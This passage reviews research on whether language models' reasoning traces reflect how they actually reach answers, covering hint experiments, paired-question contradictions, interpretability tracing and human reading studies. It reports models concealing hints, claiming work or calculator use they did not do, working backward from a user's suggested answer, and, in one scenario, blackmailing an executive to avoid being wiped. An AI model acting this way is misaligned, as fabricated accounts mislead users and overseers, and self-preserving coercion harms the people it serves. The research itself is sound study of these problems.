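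Helpful hints are the more worrying case for anyone looking for insight, because a right answer makes a trace impressive. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers of R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds more widely, a model given a helpful hint will usually write as if it had solved the problem without one.

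Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count across the 12 models Young tested, about 87.5% of the traces contained words referring to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% of traces and none of the answers.

### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Few users include an answer key in their prompts, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for post-hoc narration on ordinary questions in their 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", exactly one of which should get a Yes.

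In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in a meaningful sense, and wrongly answered No. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

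Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, so a reader would need to see both to notice that the model had changed its standard. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model is biased toward one answer for questions of a certain form and then writes an argument for it. Neither printed trace mentions this bias.

They tested 15 models and a base model on 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question, and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean toward Yes or No by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type. That lean also had to favor the wrong answer on the question the model did worse on.

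GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Raising the budget to 64,000 tokens slightly increased Sonnet's rate. With the smaller budget, Sonnet had often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger one it sometimes invented grounds for a Yes or a No.

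The lowest rates are too small to interpret, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous despite heavy filtering. That ambiguity could account for everything they found in R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 13% rate. A low rate also doesn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones, because a model that knows the facts will answer both questions correctly and pass this test whether or not it used the reasoning it gave.

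The contradictions could also arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, in which case the trace may still give the real reasons for each answer. Across models, a median of 52% of the flagged pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as different release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18%, the model used the same facts in both traces and changed its argument, which different recall can't explain. Probes could also partly detect the model's lean toward an answer from its activations before the reasoning began. Differences in recall therefore probably explain some of the contradictions, but not all.

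### Illogical shortcuts in mathematics

The paired questions expose bad arguments through wrong answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for bad arguments behind right answers, using 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. Their findings are the closest thing in this literature to feigned insight, although they can be explained without any intention to deceive.

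One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c satisfying

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that a problem had solutions only for n = 1. It found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which did not work. It then wrote, "After careful examination of the constraints, I find that" no solutions exist for n ≥ 2.

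The trace contains no such examination. A real one requires an idea, in this case infinite descent. For n ≥ 3, the equation forces b to be even, then a, then c. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, which can be halved again, and since positive integers can't shrink forever, no solution exists. For n = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3. Finding that descent would be a modest example of insight. Claude's trace has only a failed test case, a statement that the work was done, and the conclusion. The model could have done some of this work in its activations, but n = 1 is also what anyone would guess after a few failed attempts at n = 2.

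To find such cases, the researchers kept only correct answers and had an LLM judge pick out the steps the written argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of these steps, including whether it was illogical and whether this was acknowledged in the trace. The researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand. They repeated the process on problems from the 2024 competition, which was held after the models' training data ended, and confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases. Memorized solutions therefore don't explain the shortcuts.

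Shortcuts also recurred. When the team sampled new answers to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Reasoning models took shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developer, by about 17 points. They still took some, which is unsurprising when training rewards only the final answer.

In separate chats, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 could recognize their own steps as illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were aware of the errors. The result does rule out the explanation that the models couldn't tell a proof from a guess. But a model that can find a flaw when asked may still have missed it while writing.

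### A sum done one way and explained another

Researchers can use hints and paired questions to detect a false reason indirectly, from the pattern of a model's answers. With enough access to the model's activations, they can sometimes compare the method it states with the one it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers broke the model's activations into features, each tied to a recognizable concept, and traced how some features activate others.

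When asked for 36 + 59, the model used two parallel routes through its network. One estimated the size of the sum and put it somewhere near 92. The other worked on the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Only 95 fits both results.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of that method in the network. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn separately to do arithmetic in its activations, without examples of how to do so.

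Claude gave this account after the answer, when asked, so it is not a reasoning trace. If it had written out the carrying first and read the digits off that, carrying might really have been its method. The example shows that a model can give a false account of how it worked that is fluent and mathematically correct, so a reader who knows arithmetic would find nothing wrong with it.

A second case from the same study does concern written working. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do reliably without a calculator. With no hint, it claimed to have used a calculator and apparently guessed. When the user said they had got 4, the model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. Changing the user's suggested answer changed the "calculated" value to match. On an easier problem,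 which only required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

This is stronger evidence than an omission from the trace, because when the researchers suppressed the features for the user's 4 and for the division, 0.8 became less likely. But the evidence covers only a few short prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that tracing even a prompt of tens of words takes a person hours.

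### Omission and fabrication

Several researchers think that others have concluded too much from the hint experiments. A trace can leave out a cause without stating a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any account in words will always omit something, because it must compress a computation spread over a whole network. The evaluator METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model with long tasks, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. A scratchpad would not be expected to list everything that influenced the model's answer.

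Zaman and Srivastava tested whether traces that never mention a hint still carry its influence. They took a trace written with the hint present, attached it to the original question without the hint, and measured how much more probable the hinted answer became:

indirect effect = average of [p(hinted answer | question, trace written with hint) − p(hinted answer | question, ordinary trace)]

With the professor hint, the effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the traces helped change the answer. But this doesn't help a reader learn where the answer came from. A model can argue for B because a professor favored B, and that argument can influence its answer without mentioning the professor.

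They also sampled each trace many times, since a trace that usually omits a hint may sometimes mention it. For Google's gemma-3-4b-it, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a reader normally sees one trace, and if each trace has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time. For hints in metadata or in the formatting of examples, extra samples from the small models hardly helped. The LLM judge they used to detect mentions was weak, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

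The researchers decoded the activations of small models into words, layer by layer, while the models wrote traces that never mentioned the hint. Words such as "professor" often appeared in the decoded activations where the text changed direction, for example at "however" or "on the other hand". At least some of these apparent second thoughts may owe more to the hint than to the argument around them. The researchers looked only at places where such words had appeared, so they can't say what share of all "however"s this applies to.

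### Explanations that help predict behavior

Planted hints are unusual, and a test built on them measures only how a model behaves when someone is trying to mislead it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such tests will stop working as models improve and are no longer misled by the hints. It quotes Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

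Their own test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model sees the case and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two respects. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

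gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 of the remaining 20 points, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. So a model's account of its decision seems to contain some information that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

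Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men again, so the stated principle can't have decided its choice. Such cases did not mostly involve social traits, however. In a task about predicting income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race and age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble putting their criteria into words, and are not hiding a bias.

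These results are good evidence that explanations are informative about simple yes-or-no judgments. They are weaker evidence that the explanations describe how the model reached its judgment, because a false explanation can still lead to correct predictions. For example, someone who wrongly believed that Claude adds by carrying would correctly predict its answers to other two-digit sums.

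## Whether the written steps affect the answer

Right answers tend to come with sensible steps, but that doesn't show the steps produced the answers, because the model could write suitable steps around an answer that something else had settled. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model read resumes and decide whether to interview each candidate. Traces containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the text before it had already determined the outcome.

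*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes the two possibilities as causal structures. In one, the answer depends on the step. In the other, the earlier text leads to both the step and the answer, so changing the step would not change the answer. A finished trace looks the same either way, so researchers have to change the step and see what happens to the answer. Similarly, they have to change a model's activations to learn whether it uses the information a probe can read there.

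### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this idea to score every step of a trace. They treat each sentence as a step and alter it by shifting its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, or delete it if it has no numbers. They then cut the trace just after the step, force the model to answer, and record the probability it gives to the answer it had reached with its full trace.

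They do this under two conditions. The first leaves the earlier steps (the context) as the model wrote them and tests whether the step is necessary:

N = p(answer | original context, original step) − p(answer | original context, altered step)

The second also alters the numbers in all the earlier steps. It tests whether the step is sufficient, meaning that it can lead the model to the answer without correct working before it:

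S = p(answer | altered context, original step) − p(answer | altered context, altered step)

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

The formula ignores the sign of each effect, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer can score as high as one that pushes the model toward it.

In an invented example, a model is pricing 12 tickets at $4 each and writes "12 × 4 = 48". With the original context, it gives the answer 48 a probability of 0.90 after this step, or 0.70 if the 48 in the step is changed to 50. With the altered context, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.05. The drops are N = 0.20 and S = 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.25. The model then writes "Let me check: 48 ÷ 4 = 12". Altering this sentence lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.980 with the original context and from 0.053 to 0.049 with the altered one, so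 its score is 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which would make the check decorative but not the multiplication.

On the MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the lowest share of the eight models compared, at nearly 30%. High scores are rare. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps also alternate within a trace, so a reader can't skip to the part that matters.

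Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, the model calculated the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches, or 4.14 to the nearest hundredth. It then wrote, "Wait, but let me compute 10√2−10 more accurately", obtained 4.1421356, and rounded it to 4.14 again. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005. The recalculation looks like extra care, but 4.142 was already precise enough to round correctly.

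To test whether the scores mean anything, Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy largely held up when they cut the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they cut the highest-scoring steps first. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces pruned this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the new traces are 67% as long as the old ones, a reduction of a third.)

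### Why a real check can score as decorative

A low score shows that the answer didn't depend on the step at that point in that trace, but the model may still have been checking its work. The score has the same weakness as Kang and colleagues' count of corrective reflections, since there is usually no error for a check to find.

The sufficiency test partly meets this objection because it supplies the missing errors. In one of the paper's examples, the altered context points to a wrong answer, the check that follows is correct, and the model still gives the wrong answer. The model did fail to use the check, but the check was one correct sentence after a whole trace of altered numbers, so an answer based on the rest of the trace is not unreasonable. Zhao and colleagues also got the model to use such checks by steering its activations, which recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

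Steps can also be redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely mattered, even when the step was important, and attributes this to the model recovering the same information from other steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and found that, on average, over 60% of the steps in a correct trace could be cut from the end without losing the right answer. On the hardest MATH problems, the figure ranged from 46% to 85%.

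Zhao and colleagues' pruning test is useful because it removes many steps at once. If the low-scoring steps could substitute for one another, removing them together should have hurt performance. But the remaining steps may state the answer, or come close to it, and the model wrote them with the removed steps still in its context. The test therefore shows that the model can get the answer from half of a finished trace, but not that it could have produced that half without the rest.

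The cutoff of 0.005 is arbitrary and could be too high or too low. In a trace of 200 steps, each step could raise the probability of the answer by 0.005, taking it from 0 to 1, and all 200 might still count as decorative. But steering had little effect when Zhao and colleagues derived the steering direction from steps scoring below 0.03, which suggests that the model treats those steps much like steps scoring zero. By that standard, the share of decorative steps is higher than they report. The ranking of steps within a trace is more reliable than the percentages.

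Shifting numbers is also a narrow kind of edit that suits arithmetic but can make an algebraic identity obviously false. In one trace, for example, an edited check contains "4/(cos x sin x)", where the 4 should be a 1. A model that ignores such a line may be recognizing an error. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises the same problem for deleted steps, where the experiment gives a biased estimate of the step's effect if the model notices the gap and compensates.

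### Training on traces from the wrong maze

The True-Thinking Score tests steps one at a time. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked the broader question of whether a trace has to be about the problem at all. They trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance remaining. Each line of a log records a cell that the algorithm added to its list of cells to explore or finished with, so a program can check every line a model writes, which nobody can do with R1's prose.

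The team trained one model on mazes with only their solutions and another on mazes with correct logs and solutions. For a third, they swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze came with the log from a different maze, followed by its own correct solution. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, and logs written in English. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved by models trained on mazes from one generator. The other three columns show results on types of maze that the models had not trained on.

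| Model | Traces in training | Training type | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small, from scratch | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small, from scratch | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

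The small model trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on correct traces, and both did far better than the model trained without traces. When the team trained on mazes with randomly placed walls instead, the swapped-trace model scored 89.1% and the correct-trace model 56.2%. The swapped-trace model writes a trace that describes some other maze, so it must find the path by means that the trace doesn't describe. Writing the trace might still help by giving the network more passes to compute. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may instead act like an addition to the prompt that happens to make a solution more likely.

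Reinforcement learning also improved answers without improving traces. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces for the random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers that had a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One bad line makes a trace invalid by this standard, so many of the invalid traces may have been mostly sound. Still, one would expect this result from a reward that depends only on the answer.

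These experiments show that a trace can help without being relevant to the problem. But the team never altered a trace to see whether the path changed, so the experiments don't show that models trained on relevant traces ignore their content. There are also good reasons to doubt that results from these small models apply to large ones. The small models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no experience of language, so they could learn what the traces meant only from the logs. A large language model has been trained on an enormous number of arguments whose steps bear on the conclusion, so it has had ample opportunity to learn to use such steps.

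The results for Qwen3-8B support that doubt. Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with their other results, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained one, which solved 1.3% of the mazes from the training generator. But training on solutions alone worked slightly better than training on swapped traces. In four of the five types of maze tested, Qwen3-8B did worse with swapped traces than with no traces, and on the depth-first mazes correct traces beat either alternative by more than 20 points. So the content of the traces mattered in the one pretrained model the team tested, at least where the problems were neither too easy nor too unfamiliar. The team, which includes Subbarao Kambhampati, bases a wider argument against treating traces as thinking mainly on the small models.

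### Planting an error

If models make little use of their written steps, they should rarely detect a mistake in them. Experimenters can test this by inserting one. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error, and let the original model finish as if it had written everything itself.

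In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The planted error changed 1.2 to 1.5. LLaMA 3.3 70B continued from an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. This is much better evidence of error detection than DeepSeek's "aha moment", because the mistake is known, the model's output identifies it, and the correction removes it.

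Recovery rates varied widely between models. On grade-school word problems, R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, and on MATH-500 from 91.9% to 90.0%. On the word problems, LLaMA 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues ran the models through outside providers and could not be certain that every provider passed on the planted text properly. If R1's provider did not, R1 was solving the problems from scratch, which would produce similar scores. The errors were also fairly easy to catch, since many contradicted the question. A flawed plan would be harder to detect and closer to the kind of mistake that insight is supposed to fix.

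von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a larger test on nine open-weight reasoning models. They took problems that all nine could solve and interfered with each model's own trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. Some of the seven interventions were hostile, such as a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of a trace about something else. Others inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. After each one, the model continued eight times.

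The models nearly always recovered, though the smallest had more trouble. In untouched traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply right after most interventions, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Expressions of doubt therefore respond to what is in the trace, but they also respond to text that is merely unfamiliar. When the other model's correct step appeared, one model wrote, "Wait, actually, that's correct", and carried on.

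The paraphrase was meant to be harmless, but it lowered accuracy the most consistently. It removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the new style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. Von Recum and colleagues infer that doubt helps models recover. They may well be right, but the paraphrase changed the style of everything the model had written, so the lower accuracy could come from the shorter traces or another feature of the style. Kou and colleagues' small Qwen model stopped writing "wait" during reinforcement learning and became more accurate, so the word itself can't be essential. Silver and colleagues saw a similar dependence on style in QwQ-32B, which solved 66.4% of the word problems after an error in its own opening, but only 24.0% after an error in another model's opening.

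Von Recum and colleagues also tested the word "Wait" directly by adding it after each intervention, using logic problems. When the trace had moved to an unrelated topic early on, adding the word raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong reasoning step, it raised the rate by less than 1 point, but the models usually recovered anyway, so there was little room for improvement. The word seems to help a model return to the question, but this test provides little evidence about whether it helps the model find a subtle mistake.

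### Correcting an error or ignoring it

A model that recovers from a planted error may have corrected the faulty step, or it may have ignored the step, in which case the recovery is evidence that the step was decorative. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They planted errors in traces that had led Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model from Google, to correct answers. A language model then judged whether Gemma had ignored the error, corrected it explicitly or followed it to a wrong answer.

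| Questions | Original accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the easy word problems, Gemma almost always reached the right answer despite the planted error. The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the error. This fits the contrast between easy and hard questions that Boppana and colleagues found in R1's activations.

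The planted errors were altered numbers in the word problems and misleading statements in the other questions. Jia and Mu therefore tried altered numbers on harder, multistep arithmetic, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those errors, compared with 3.9% on the word problems. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators' 24% was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU.

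The distinction between ignoring and correcting an error is much less certain. When Jia and Mu varied the judge's instructions, the share of recoveries that it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on almost every case. Where they disagreed with the original labels, they mostly saw no correction where the judge had reported one. Studies that rely on an LLM judge alone therefore likely overstate the rate of explicit self-correction.

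A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 followed only 2.7% to 16.8% of the errors, depending on the test. Training on reasoning traces appears to make models less easily misled by text already written. This is good for accuracy, but it makes recovery from errors harder to interpret.

A wrong answer after an edit is ambiguous too, because the edit may just have confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses this by designing each edit to imply one particular new answer. Suppose the tickets in the earlier example cost $48 plus a $5 booking fee, for a total of $53. If an experimenter changes the 48 to 50 and the model answers 55, the model has used the altered step. If it answers 61, the edit has disrupted the work in some other way. This test is stricter than counting wrong answers, and it would improve most of the experiments above.

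### Resampling from a sentence

Another approach avoids planted text altogether and compares what the model writes with what it might have written instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, went through traces sentence by sentence. At each one, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. Among the continuations from before, they kept those that opened with a sentence of different meaning, and then compared the two sets of final answers:

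importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the sentence made no difference.

The few sentences with large effects were typically plans or expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking. Calculations mattered less. Forced answering gave the opposite ranking, with calculations on top, because a plan may determine the answer without containing any of it. A model that has to answer right after choosing a method hasn't yet used it. The True-Thinking Score also depends on forced answers, so it will tend to undervalue plans and changes of course, the steps that matter most to anyone looking for insight.

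In one trace, the model's chance of a right answer rose when it tried a new method, not when it decided to recheck its work. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits. The chance of a right answer fell steadily through sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20. It jumped at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal (419,430) and from there to binary.

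The model gets 19 by calculation, flags the conflict with 20, and rechecks its arithmetic. The explanation for the conflict, "because leading zeros are not counted", first appears in sentence 66. That sentence is the best candidate for an insight in the trace, since it shows why the first approach failed and how to repair it, but the model already had the right answer by then. It got that answer by switching to a slower and more reliable method.

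Bogdan and colleagues' main results come from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence can more easily change the outcome on such problems, so sentences that do are probably rarer on easier or harder ones. The importance measure also has no sign, so a "Wait" that ruins a sound approach counts as much as one that rescues a bad one. The method takes a lot of compute, since a trace of average length (144 sentences) needs at least 14,400 continuations.

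Removing a sentence also doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the trace. They used this method on a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some traces that ended in blackmail contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four reasoning models, these lines were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the executive. Sentences that set out the plan were harder to remove and had larger effects. A reader would probably have picked the survival lines as the explanation, for the same reason that readers pick out "aha".

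In the same scenario, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect. Replacements that the model had generated in context had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Artificial edits can therefore make a model's text look less influential than it is. The True-Thinking Score and the planted-error experiments both use artificial edits, which is another reason to think they overestimate how many steps are idle.

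Resampling can also show an influence that no single sentence reveals. Macar and colleagues studied traces that had been influenced by a professor's hint but didn't mention it. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they moved these traces to the same questions without the hint, but they attached increasingly long portions of each trace. The hinted answer became more likely as the portions grew, usually gradually. Across all the traces they collected for these questions, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The hint may therefore work partly by making the model reconsider less, which a reader couldn't detect from a single trace.

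## Why readers over-read traces, and how reliable the same signs are in people

Unlike an experimenter, who can resample a trace hundreds of times, an ordinary reader sees one trace and has to judge it by its wording. Several teams have measured how well people do this. Their results are mixed and don't fully support the common warning that reasoning text fools people.

### Judging an answer with and without its trace

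In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems that most of them could not solve. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

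The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Models other than R1 wrote the summaries and arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
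| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted more of the right ones. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 41.9% with the trace. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, the highest of the five groups.

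People accepted more wrong answers only when they saw the one-sided argument, and the rise was about 4 points. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgments, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers is more likely to be real, though a larger study would have to confirm it. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. That finding also supports the general worry that explanations lead people to accept wrong answers.

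The study's better evidence of over-reading comes from a follow-up question. After each problem, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts for the group that saw R1's trace:

| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
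| No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When participants thought the trace had helped, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right. When they thought it had not helped, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so they told the two apart much better. Participants said whether the trace had helped after judging the answer, so accepting the answer may have made the trace seem helpful, rather than the reverse. Either way, readers' sense of having followed the model's reasoning was a poor guide to whether the reasoning had worked.

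That sense was also a poor guide to where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them see how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the real trace. Yet DeepSeek-V3 wrote that argument afterward from only the question and the answer, with no information about how R1 had worked.

### Useful text and readable text

Raw traces are hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) describes a study in which 100 people each read five questions about the timing of events, with an answer and one of four kinds of trace. On a five-point scale, R1's traces averaged 3.4 for qualities such as predictability and ease of following. Summaries of R1's traces, explanations based on them and short traces generated by a program all scored above 4 on every quality. R1's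 traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, while the other kinds scored below 3.

Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on each kind of trace. R1's traces gave the most accurate results for three of the four, while the program's traces, which readers found clearest, were among the least useful for training. Length probably explains part of both results, since R1's traces are long and the summaries had a limit of 100 words. The ratings also measure only whether people felt they understood. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a trace can be useful to a model without being clear to people.

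People who find a full trace exhausting may be less impressed by it. But most readers see traces as short excerpts in papers or tidy summaries in products, which leave out the false starts that might have put them off.

### Telling which step led to which

A reader who treats "Wait" as a turning point is making a claim about which sentences led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can judge this. They chose target sentences from traces that R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school word problems. For each target, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again, with no randomness in the sampling. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one.

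Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question marked four sentences that came before a target sentence, and participants had to pick the only one whose removal changed the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin after the deletion. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, familiarity with reasoning text and extra time made no clear difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

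In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When Levy and colleagues removed that sentence, the model began the next one with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it includes the 60 meters.

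This example also shows why the low score overstates how badly people read. The 60 meters is in the question, so deleting the restatement removes no information. The filler sentence affects what kind of sentence comes next, but the model would probably have used the 60 meters either way. Someone who picks the restatement has understood the arithmetic and failed only to predict how a deletion would change the wording. The study still shows that readers can't tell by looking which sentences influence what a model writes next, and that some of those sentences look like padding.

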